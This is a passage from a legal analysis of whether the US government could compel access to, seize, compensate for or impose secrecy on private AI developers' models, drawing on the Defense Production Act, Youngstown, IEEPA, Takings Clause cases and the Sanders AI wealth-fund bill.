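Government funding was also due to run out on December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) described another temporary funding law as the most likely outcome. But new funding alone would not keep the Defense Production Act in force, because the September law wrote a fixed expiration date into the act, and Congress would have to change that date again.

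If the act lapsed, the president would lose the general powers to place priority orders and allocate goods. A separate 1975 law preserves the power to direct materials and services towards domestic energy supply, and the act's own wording extends the power to obtain information for two years after the act ends. Neither power would give the government a reliable way to obtain a model.

Congress has also considered a longer renewal of the act, to September 30, 2031. Representatives from both parties introduced the bill, H.R. 7688, on February 25, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

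The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would narrow Title I in several places. The president could act only on what was "necessary" for national defence, rather than "necessary or appropriate". Control over the civilian distribution of a material would require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and would last at most a year, with a possible 180-day extension.

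The Congressional Research Service reads the emergency requirement as a limit on priority orders generally, but the bill places it in section 101(b), alongside the existing scarcity findings. Under that wording, the president would have to declare an emergency to divert a large quantity of chips from the civilian market, but not to send an order to a single developer.

In other respects the bill would help the government, by raising the maximum fine to $100,000 and letting agencies waive or revise their own regulations to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. If that category included frontier models, officials would have another way to avoid the rule that lets suppliers refuse unfamiliar orders. The bill's changes to Title I would leave the courts to settle the disputes over weights, retraining and usage restrictions.

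### The ruling that would settle it

The most useful ruling would decide whether Title I lets the government order something that a company does not supply to anyone. If the Supreme Court said no, the government could not use any part of section 101 to order retraining or to obtain weights that a developer had never supplied. If it said yes, developers would have to challenge such orders under the Constitution. A further ruling would be needed on whether the government can demand access without usage restrictions, which depends on whether the president's power to set "conditions" includes removing the seller's conditions.

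Settling this question in court would take a final judgment on an actual order, preferably from the Supreme Court. A temporary restraining order would not be enough, because at that stage a judge only predicts who will probably win. The government has reason to avoid a ruling, since a single defeat would take away much of the leverage it gets from legal uncertainty. A developer may not be able to force one either, since courts are reluctant to rule on an order that nobody has issued. Congress could resolve the matter sooner by stating in the act whether a company must supply things it does not ordinarily sell, the clarification Baker asked for in 2021.

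## Whether a US president can seize a company without Congress

The Defense Production Act no longer includes a power to requisition property, so a president who wanted to take over an AI developer would have to find another statute or rely on the Constitution alone. President Truman relied on the Constitution when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The Supreme Court ruled against him that year in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which is still the leading decision on the question.

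### How Truman lost the steel mills

Late in 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steel companies and their workers' union failed to agree on a new contract. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body, and the union postponed its strike. The union accepted the terms the board proposed, but the companies refused them. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952.

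A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's mills. He cited no particular statute, only the Constitution, the laws in general and his position as commander in chief. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf, and the companies could still pay dividends. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, accepting that Congress could choose a different course, but Congress took no action.

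The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 a district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard argument on May 12 and 13, and ruled six to three for the companies on June 2. The government kept the mills for almost five weeks after the first ruling against it.

Justice Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. It called the requisition procedure in the Defense Production Act too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have let presidents seize plants to stop strikes.

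Without a statute authorizing the seizure, Truman needed authority from the Constitution. Black held that the commander in chief's power over a theatre of war did not allow him to take private property at home to keep a labour dispute from halting production. "This is a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities," he wrote. Truman also could not rely on the president's duty to execute the laws, because his order carried out his own policy, not one Congress had adopted. Black had no doubt that Congress could have authorized the same seizure.

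The government also argued that the companies should wait and sue for compensation. Black replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for property that officials had taken unlawfully, and that the harm from the government running a going business would be hard to measure. An AI developer seeking an injunction would make both points, and the loss of secret model weights would be even harder to measure.

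### Jackson's categories and an AI developer

All six justices in the majority wrote opinions, and later courts have relied most on Justice Jackson's. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court treated it as the accepted framework for judging this kind of presidential action. Jackson wrote that a president's powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" depending on what Congress has done, and he distinguished three situations.

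1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Presidential authority is then at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the act carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Power is then "at its lowest ebb", and the president can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

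Justice Jackson placed Truman's seizure of the steel mills in the category where a president's power is weakest, when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress had already legislated on the subject. It had provided for seizing plants that failed to fill compulsory orders, condemning property the government needed, and imposing a cooling-off period in national strikes, but Truman had used none of these procedures.

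If a president seized an AI developer today without relying on a statute, the government and the company would argue over whether Congress had been silent on such seizures or had opposed them. The government would say Congress had been silent. In 1947 Congress voted down a proposal to let presidents seize strike-bound plants, but it has never voted down one for AI developers. The requisition title of the Defense Production Act has also lapsed, so a president would no longer be ignoring a procedure Congress had set out there.

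The developer would reply that Congress let that power lapse while keeping two narrower seizure statutes, and that a president who bypassed them would escape their conditions. Justice Frankfurter's opinion would support this argument. He counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had authorized the seizure of production, transport, communications or storage facilities, each time with limits. This record makes it hard to infer that Congress meant presidents to have the same power without limits.

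The developer has the stronger argument if the government wants its models for military use or a national project, because the surviving statutes deal with supply. Those statutes are less relevant to a seizure meant to stop a dangerous model from causing imminent harm. Congress has not set a procedure for such a seizure, and a court might place it in the zone of twilight.

### The plant-seizure statutes

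Two of the statutes are still in force. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which Truman could have used, appears in the U.S. Code as *Utilization of industry*. The other statute, *Industrial mobilization*, is in title 10, which covers the armed forces. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Procurement of ships and material during war*, President George H. W. Bush cited section 18 and the forerunners of the title 10 provision in an executive order of January 8, 1991, about a week before the Gulf War air campaign began.

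| | Section 18 | Title 10 provision |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | At any time, if national security calls for prompt delivery | In war, or when war is imminent |
| What the government can order | Articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission | Necessary products or materials that the company makes or could make |
| What allows a seizure | The company refuses or fails to fill the order | The company refuses |
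| What the government can seize | Any plant, mine or other facility of that company | A plant that makes, or could readily make, arms or necessary military supplies |
| Notice to Congress | 60 days of session, for orders above $25 million | None |
| What the owner receives | Fair and just rental | Fair and just rental |

Section 18 can work quickly. Justice Clark, who voted against Truman because of these statutes, noted that in September 1918 the army served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania enamelling company and seized its plant the same day. Truman's lawyers never explained why the government could not have placed orders for steel and seized the mills if the companies failed to deliver.

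Congress added the waiting period in 1973 and let either chamber block a large order by resolution. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single chamber cannot exercise this kind of veto, but a court could strike out the veto and keep the notice and the waiting period. An agency might try to avoid the notice and the wait by ordering less than $25 million worth of goods. Clark observed that an order need not cover a plant's whole capacity before the president can seize it, so a small order could in principle lead to a large seizure. A judge might see the small order as a pretext, particularly because the government may run the plant only to produce articles or materials it requires.

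A data centre is a facility in the ordinary sense, and section 18 could cover the building and the machines in it. But the facility has to belong to the company that failed to fill the order. That is a problem where a developer rents its computers, because the data centre then belongs to a cloud company, which sells computing time rather than articles. The title 10 provision fits data centres less well because it covers only manufacturing plants. Both provisions would cover a chip factory.

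Courts have once had to decide how broadly to read this sort of language. In April 1944 President Roosevelt seized the Chicago properties of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer, under a wartime statute covering plants, mines and facilities equipped for manufacture, production or mining. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) recounts that the government sued over a second, wider seizure that December and lost in the district court. An appeals court reversed, holding that "production" included handling and transporting goods. The government returned the properties in October 1945, and the Supreme Court then vacated the appeals court's ruling because the case was moot.

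The appeals court's approach would help the government argue that a data centre "produces" models, although the ruling is not binding. The 1944 seizure was also less effective than it looked, because the company's chairman, Sewell Avery, went on managing most of its affairs by telephone after soldiers carried him out of his office.

The model itself is not a facility, so the government would have to order the weights as an "article" and seize the data centre if the developer failed to supply them. Unlike the Defense Production Act, section 18 does not mention services. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things, not digital files sent electronically. Officials could ask for the weights on a physical drive, but a court might well decide that this does not make the weights an article. The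 provision for rental also suggests that Congress meant property that the government uses and returns.

Even if weights count as articles, section 18 is poorly suited to pooling. It covers only goods whose procurement Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work the Department of Energy now does. A model meant for a civilian project, or for one shared with other countries, would not qualify.

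### Emergency economic powers

A president can also declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The declaration activates powers that Congress has already placed in other statutes. The best known of these is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, which presidents mostly use for sanctions. IEEPA applies only to threats that come wholly or substantially from outside the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress can end an emergency only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

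A president could probably meet the threat condition by pointing to Chinese espionage or a foreign military AI programme. The requirement that a foreign country or foreign national have "any interest" in the property would be harder to meet, although courts have read those words broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze an American charity's assets because foreigners had a beneficial interest in them, even though the charity held legal title.

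Government lawyers might make the same argument about an AI developer with foreign investors. The company would answer that an investor owns shares, not the company's weights or computers, and that the government can freeze the foreigner's shares alone. If one foreign shareholder were enough, IEEPA would cover most large American companies, and a court would want better evidence that Congress intended this.

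IEEPA also mainly allows the government to block property, not to confiscate it. The owner of blocked property keeps title but needs a licence to sell, move or use it, whereas confiscation transfers the title. Congress added a confiscation clause in 2001, but it applies only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only to property of the foreign persons, organizations or countries responsible. The clause plainly does not cover an American developer. If a president could show a foreign interest, blocking might help a project that wanted to stop a company from operating, but it would not give the project the company's models.

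Congress has also exempted informational materials from IEEPA, barring presidents from using the law to regulate the import or export of information in any format. Two federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that weights are information too, since they are a list of numbers. The government would answer that weights work more like a machine than a publication, and the exemption excludes some export-controlled material. Because the exemption protects imports and exports, it would be more useful to a company that wanted to publish its weights abroad than to one resisting an order to deliver them within the United States.

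### Iranian assets and emergency tariffs

The government's most helpful precedent is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). After Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in 1979, President Carter used IEEPA to block Iranian government assets. The deal that freed the hostages in January 1981 required the United States to release those assets, although American creditors had obtained court orders against the assets. Carter ordered banks to transfer the assets and cancelled the creditors' claims on them. President Reagan then suspended the creditors' lawsuits and sent their claims against Iran to an international tribunal.

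Dames & Moore, an engineering company that Iran owed more than $3 million, challenged these measures and lost. The Supreme Court held that IEEPA authorized the cancellations and transfers. It found no statute that specifically authorized suspending the lawsuits, which put the suspension in the zone of twilight, but upheld it because Congress had long accepted presidents' settlements of claims against foreign governments.

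A president who had promised an AI model to an international project would cite this case because it upheld orders requiring American banks to transfer property abroad under an international agreement. But the property belonged to Iran, and the American company lost a way to collect a debt, not its own business. Congress also has no comparable history of accepting peacetime seizures of American technology companies.

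In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs, and the majority described *Dames & Moore* as "exceedingly narrow". Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, the three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine, rejected any exception to it for emergency statutes. Kavanaugh replied in dissent that courts do not use the doctrine "as a thumb on the scale against the president" in foreign affairs cases (quoted by CBS News).

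The part of the opinion that all six justices in the majority joined matters more to a developer, because it does not depend on the doctrine. IEEPA lists what a president may do with foreign-linked property, such as block, regulate, compel and prohibit. The majority reasoned that if Congress had meant to include tariffs, it would have named them, as it had in other statutes. The same argument works against seizing a company. Congress wrote "take immediate possession" in section 18 and "confiscate" in IEEPA's own clause on attackers, so it knew how to grant those powers. The government's best remaining argument rests on the words "direct and compel", which the Court did not have to define in the tariff case.

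Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives a president little additional power to seize an AI company. It lets a president take control of radio stations after proclaiming an emergency, and of wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or threat of war, with compensation to the owners. Training a model is not communication in any normal sense, even though data centres send and receive data. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, think courts would probably reject a reading of either this act or IEEPA broad enough to force American developers into a government review system. Seizing a developer would require an even broader reading.

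### What the government could still argue

A president's lawyers would probably try to distinguish *Youngstown* rather than ask the Supreme Court to overrule it. They would say that the case involved a strike and that several justices in the majority had left room for a graver emergency. Justice Clark thought that where Congress had set no procedure, the president's power depended on the gravity of the situation. Burton noted that the country did not face an imminent invasion or attack. Frankfurter expressly declined to decide whether a president could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Counting the three dissenters, six justices stopped short of ruling out every seizure without a statute.

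This suggests that a careful administration would seize the developer for a fixed number of days, ask Congress to approve, and base its order on intelligence of an attack, for example that a foreign state was about to steal the weights or was already using the model against the power grid. Judges would be reluctant to second-guess that intelligence. The administration's constitutional argument would come from Chief Justice Vinson's dissent, which argued that a president must be able to preserve the situation until Congress can act.

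But the emergency in 1952 was serious too. The United States had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea, and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett swore that a stoppage would immediately cut weapons production. The companies did not contest this evidence. Vinson complained that the majority had treated the gravity of the emergency as irrelevant. A developer challenging a seizure would want a judge to take roughly the majority's approach. A court can accept everything the government tells it about a threat and still find that the president has no power to seize a company in response.

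Jackson answered the argument from necessity more directly, writing that the framers knew about emergencies and knew that they offer a ready pretext for taking power. He added that Congress could grant emergency powers quickly when needed, and had often done so. He would give a president wide latitude to use force against the outside world, but not to use that military authority on the country's own industries.

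These replies are strong against a seizure meant to supply an AI project, which would need the developer's assets for months or years. They are weaker against a seizure lasting a few days during an actual attack, which a court might let stand. In 1952 the appeals court could leave the mills with the government while the case continued without in effect deciding it, but during a similar delay officials could copy an AI developer's weights. One solution would be to let officials guard the data centre and stop anything from leaving it, but forbid them to copy the model until the court had ruled.

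## What the US Constitution requires the government to pay

Congress can authorize a seizure that a president alone probably cannot order. If it did, the owners of an AI developer would rely mainly on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which guarantees just compensation. How well the clause protects them depends on what officials take. The government would owe roughly the market price for a whole company, but might owe very little for a copy of its model.

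### Authority and public use

Officials cannot use eminent domain until Congress gives them the power. An 1888 statute lets a federal officer who has authority to acquire land for public use condemn it in court. Under a 1931 law, the government gets title on the day it files a declaration of taking and deposits its own estimate of the price. Both laws cover real estate, so the government could use them to take a data centre and its land, but not an AI developer's shares or model weights. Congress would have to pass a new law for those.

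Congress has done something similar for whole businesses. A 1973 act moved the lines of bankrupt north-eastern railways into Conrail, a new company with federal backing, and paid the old owners largely in securities of doubtful value. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1974 because the owners could sue the government for any shortfall. The largest of them, Penn Central, settled for about $2.1 billion in 1980, more than four years after it lost its railway.

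The public use requirement would rarely stop a taking that Congress had approved. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a Connecticut city could take people's homes for a private redevelopment scheme, because economic development is a public purpose. A taking for a national AI laboratory would pass that test easily, though the outcome would be less certain if the recipient were foreign. *Kelo* still lets courts block a taking whose real aim is to benefit a particular private party, so a law that gave one developer's model to a politically favoured rival would be the most vulnerable to challenge.

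### Why the owner usually gets money, not an injunction

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Knick* that courts will not block an authorized taking as long as the owner can sue for payment. The owner would sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears large money claims against the United States, and could recover interest for the delay in payment.

The Supreme Court has applied this rule to trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a trial judge had barred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from using or disclosing a pesticide maker's confidential data. The Court threw out that order because Monsanto could claim compensation later. A developer would therefore struggle to stop an authorized seizure of its weights on takings grounds, even though disclosure cannot be undone.

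A court may block a taking if the owner has no way to claim compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) attributes that result to the state law's lack of a compensation procedure, and advises legislators to provide one. In *Monsanto*, by contrast, the federal statute sent disputes over value to arbitration first. If Congress wanted to seize model weights quickly, it could copy that arrangement, which would make both an injunction and a generous court award less likely.

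An owner may also be able to recover money for a seizure that turns out to be unlawful. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), a federal appeals court let landlords seek compensation for the pandemic ban on evictions, although the Supreme Court had already found that the agency behind the ban lacked the power to impose it. The appeals court allowed the claim because the agency had acted in good faith and within its general duties. A developer whose weights were seized before a judge could act might cite this decision against Justice Black's concern, in the steel case, that owners could not recover for unauthorized seizures.

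### Which assets count as property

Land, buildings, shares and movable goods are all property under the Takings Clause. The Supreme Court confirmed this for movable goods in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a New Deal programme that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government. Officials argued that the growers kept a possible share of the proceeds and could have sold their grapes for wine instead. Eight justices rejected this and held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as it must when it takes land. The same rule would apply to an order to surrender chips.

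A developer's right to use rented computers is less secure. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a customer had a valuable contract to buy steel from a company whose entire output the government requisitioned during the First World War. The customer received no compensation, because the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. But in *International Paper v. United States* (1931), a mill that leased rights to water from a canal recovered compensation when the government requisitioned the water power. A developer would want to show that it leases particular machines in a particular building. If it only buys computing time from a cloud company, the cloud company might be the only one with a claim.

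Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the government can use any patented invention without permission, or authorize a contractor to do so. The patent owner cannot get an injunction against that use, but can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". The section also covers copyright, which would include code that people wrote. Courts have not settled whether the Takings Clause also protects patents. Musser notes that a federal appeals court rejected such a claim in 2006, and that the Supreme Court described patents in 2018 as public franchises that the executive can sometimes cancel.

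Patents and copyright give model weights little protection. A mathematical process produces the weights, so they probably lack the human author that copyright requires. Much of what goes into them is data selection and practical skill that nobody could define in a patent application. Musser concludes that trade secret law is often the only protection.

*Monsanto* is the leading authority for treating trade secrets as property under the Takings Clause, but it protected only some of the company's data. Monsanto had given the EPA safety data to register its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use that data when evaluating competitors' products. The company could claim for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the governing statute guaranteed confidentiality. It could not claim for data submitted before or after, because without that guarantee it had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.

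This suggests that Congress could get weights cheaply by requiring developers to surrender them as a condition of a licence to sell AI, without promising to keep them secret. Musser reports that scholars disagree about whether this would work. *Horne* gives developers their best argument, because the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of a grower's crop. But the Court distinguished raisins from pesticides, which are dangerous and need a licence, and a government would argue that frontier models are more like pesticides.

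A developer must also identify its secrets specifically. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge refused an injunction in March 2026. The judge accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but criticized xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading", as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The company has appealed. A developer defending its weights would find this easier, since it could point to a specific file and the measures it takes to guard that file.

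### When restrictions amount to a taking

A government that wants exclusivity might forbid a company to train new models rather than seize its property. Courts judge most such restrictions by the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal lost a claim over the city's refusal to allow a tower above the station. Under this test, courts weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The government must normally pay if a restriction leaves property with no economic use, although judges disagree about whether that rule extends beyond land.

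*United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) is probably the most useful precedent for the government. During the Second World War, federal officials ordered gold mines to close to move miners and equipment to more essential work. The owners lost their business for almost three years, but the Supreme Court awarded them nothing because the government had never occupied or used the mines. A ban on large training runs looks similar but milder, because a developer could keep selling its existing models. If an international project only needed member states to shut down private training, the US government might therefore owe developers very little. A permanent ban on selling existing models would give their owners a much stronger claim.

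### Whether copying the weights is a taking

In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because competitors do not have it, so an owner who can no longer exclude others has lost the property. The government would argue that a copy takes nothing because the developer loses only exclusivity. The Court considered a version of this argument and called the data's continuing usefulness to its owner irrelevant.

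The dispute over President Nixon's papers also helps developers argue for compensation. In 1974 Congress kept Nixon's White House papers and tapes but allowed him to consult them, the reverse of a case where the owner keeps the property and the government gets access. A federal appeals court held in 1992 that this was a taking, because access did not restore his right to keep other people out. The government paid his estate $18 million in 2000.

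The government's better argument is that it would use the copy privately, whereas the EPA was using Monsanto's data to help rivals sell competing products. If a defence agency ran a copied model only on its own secure computers, rivals would gain nothing, and a court applying the *Penn Central* test might find little economic damage. The developer would reply that the government is itself a customer and that each additional copy increases the risk of theft.

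The developer probably has the stronger argument, because *Monsanto* protects the right to exclude and an order to hand over a file looks more like the appropriation in *Horne* than like ordinary regulation. But the developer could win and still collect almost nothing, because courts compensate owners for what they lose. In 1926 the Supreme Court awarded no money to a small Virginia railway that the government had formally controlled during the First World War, because the railway could show no loss.

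### Market value and the government's own demand

Compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The property's value to the government does not count. Even if a model saved the Pentagon ten times what any customer would pay for it, the developer would receive only the market price.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Pung v. Isabella County* that after a fair tax sale, the owner is normally entitled only to the surplus from the auction. A Michigan county had auctioned a family's home for $76,008 over a tax debt of about $2,200, although it had assessed the home at $194,400, and the family wanted market value. The Court added that even in eminent domain cases it had "refused to designate market value as the sole measure" of compensation.

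A post on The Volokh Conspiracy criticizes the decision for neglecting precedents that look to the owner's loss. The decision probably does little harm to developers. *Surplus Proceeds, Not Fair Market Value*, a note by the law firm FBT Gibbons, interprets it as leaving ordinary takings under the market-value rule. Courts have long used other standards when a market price is too hard to find, as it would be for a leading closed model, so this exception matters more for weights than for shares.

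Courts also leave out value that the government's own demand has created. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the government requisitioned a steam tug during the Second World War, when its need for vessels had pushed up the price of tugs. The Supreme Court held that the owner could not charge the government for that increase. If an AI developer's shares jumped because Congress was debating a national project, a court would look for the price before the debate began. The court would find it harder to decide how much of that earlier price came from years of ordinary defence contracts.

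### Paying for temporary control

In 1942 the US Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes, hired most of the staff, and stayed for more than three years. The lower courts awarded rent of $70,000 a year, plus about $46,000 for unusual damage to the machinery. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the company could also claim compensation for its "trade routes", meaning the customers who had gone elsewhere. An owner can usually move the business when the government takes a building permanently, but Kimball had to wait to get its plant back and could not serve its customers in the meantime.

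Two years later, in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court ruled on a seizure that had left the company running its own mine. The government had taken control of the mine in May 1943 to avert a strike and kept it until October. During that time the company operated under federal orders, including a costly wage decision. The Court rejected the argument that this was only token control and made the government pay about $2,200, the loss that resulted from the wage decision. Four justices reasoned that a government that takes over a business also takes on its losses. Justice Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, would have made it pay only for losses that its own orders caused.

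That disagreement would matter to a developer that spends more than it earns. The four justices' view would require the government to cover the developer's whole deficit for the period of government control, while Reed's view would let it leave the owners with any deficit they would have had without that control.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has no debt, and its shares are worth $500 billion the day before news of a takeover breaks. Investors attribute $100 billion of that to its current model and the rest to its computers, customers, staff and future models. Renting the whole business would cost 10% of its value a year. The current model will be obsolete in two years, and until then the company could have earned $1 billion a year in profit by selling the government access to it. The figures below exclude interest and lawyers' fees.

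| What the government does | Calculation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the whole company | Market value | $500 billion |
| Runs it for a year and returns it undamaged | 10% of $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Runs it for a year and returns it worth $350 billion | $50 billion rent plus $150 billion lost value | Up to $200 billion |
| Leaves the owners running it, under orders that cost them $12 billion | The loss that the orders cause | $12 billion |
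| Copies the weights and keeps them secret | Two years of lost government sales | $2 billion |
| Copies the weights and lets competitors use them, which cuts the model's value by 40% | 40% of $100 billion | $40 billion |
| Publishes the weights | The full value of the model | $100 billion |

The purchase price is the most certain of these figures, but both sides would still dispute it. The owners would ask for a control premium, since buyers of whole companies usually pay more per share than the market price. A 30% premium would add $150 billion. If the government paid two years late, simple interest at 4% would add another $40 billion. The government would try to exclude any increase in the share price caused by its own emergency demand.

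The cost of controlling a company for a year depends mostly on its condition when the owners get it back. *Kimball Laundry* supports a claim for lost customers. If the company lost value because researchers resigned, the government would argue that this was an indirect loss of the kind courts often refuse to compensate. The owners would answer that a going business includes its team. The rent is also open to dispute if the company has no profits. That could suggest it has no rental value, although investors pay for such companies because they expect profits later.

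The secret copy would cost the government 0.4% of the $500 billion it would pay for the company. The government might offer less, arguing that it would never have bought that much access, or the owners might demand part of the cost of training an equivalent model. Neither argument would bring the figure close to $500 billion. The Takings Clause is therefore a weak financial deterrent to a state that only wants a capable model.

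### The Sanders proposal

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies without paying their owners. The bill describes the transfer as an excise tax. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from large AI models, AI data centres, AI hardware or advanced robotics. Companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI operations.

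Each company would pay by issuing new shares until the Treasury held 50% of every class. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares that must create another 100. Existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The stake held by the invented developer's shareholders would fall from $500 billion to about $250 billion. Whenever the company later issued shares, including to employees, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury.

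A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as the government's stake allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend from the fund would pay every American more than $1,000.

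Sanders justifies his proposal by arguing that developers built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, much of it taken without permission. He cites the public funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, objects that those funds came from resources the governments already owned or controlled. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, is more sympathetic but doubts that the fund would bring in much revenue. AI companies rarely pay dividends, so to raise money the fund might have to sell the shares that give it influence.

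### A tax or a taking

Ilya Somin, who rejected the tax label in a post for The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that taking half of something is still a taking. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that a cable box on a landlord's roof required payment. He also points out that a tax normally raises money, whereas Sanders openly wants control. If developers used other people's work illegally, Somin thinks those people should sue for damages, since giving shares to the government would not compensate them. If he is right, the government would have to pay roughly what the fund is worth, $7 trillion.

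The best reply is in *Sharing the Algorithm*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose work inspired the bill. The paper argues that Congress has a broad power to tax and that nothing requires taxpayers to pay in cash. Its main precedent is *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid partly in empty shells. The paper also argues that issuing new shares only dilutes the old ones and does not confiscate them.

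Dilution is only a partial answer, because owners lose value and votes either way. A larger obstacle, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge, is that courts have tended to treat a demand for money as a tax and a demand for a specific asset as a taking. No court has decided whether publicly traded shares are close enough to money for a demand for them to count as a tax. Oyster shells were ordinary goods with a known cash value, but a block of shares that carries half the votes in a company is harder to describe that way. In their article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not envisage the government acquiring a controlling interest.

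Glogower (2024) lists three signs that a measure is a taking: it singles out particular owners, it targets particular property, and it serves a particular public purpose instead of general spending. The Sanders bill largely avoids the first, since it covers a whole industry by a general rule, but it does target particular property. The evidence on the third is mixed, because the dividends would fund broad public benefits while the votes would serve a specific plan to steer AI.

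Congress could improve its chances by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies choose to pay in shares. A company that owed $250 billion would probably have to hand over shares anyway. The takings argument would be weaker, but the owners could argue that this was a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. If courts agreed, a state with no AI developers would still owe its portion, which would make the tax unworkable. *The Constitution and Public Finance* (2026) explains that this is why it matters so much which taxes count as direct, and the Supreme Court left that uncertain in *Moore v. United States* (2024).

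The government would answer that it was taxing an activity. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), the Court upheld a corporate tax as an excise on doing business in corporate form. But that tax was 1% of income, and this one would take half of a company's value at once. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax would probably look like a property tax in economic effect.

As drafted, the bill seems more likely than not to fail unless the government pays compensation, mainly because it demands control of specific companies rather than a sum of money. A version payable in cash, at a much lower rate, would have a fair chance. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that the likely alternative is private bargains between the president and the companies. A shareholding that a company voluntarily agrees to would avoid the takings problem. Even a valid tax paid in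 shares would give the government only votes and board seats, and the company would keep its model weights. To move the weights into a state project, the government would still need the board's agreement or another law.

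## Whether the US government can make private AI research secret

An exclusive international project would not stay exclusive for long if outsiders could learn its methods from papers, patents or former employees. The US government can forbid people to disclose some kinds of private research without taking over the company that did it, and such a ban would cost far less than buying an AI developer. Its main tools are secrecy orders on patent applications, the classification system for government information, and the Atomic Energy Act. None of them covers the ordinary research of a developer that files no patent application and does no secret work for the government.

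### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep the contents of a patent application secret. Congress first allowed such orders during wartime in 1917, and the 1951 act extended them to peacetime.

The US Patent and Trademark Office screens every new patent application for material that might affect national security, according to its *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing* (2023). If it finds any in a private inventor's application, it shows the application to the defence agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order if one of those agencies concludes that disclosure would harm national security. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), complained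 that the office was subservient to the agencies, because it cannot refuse to issue an order or lift one by itself.

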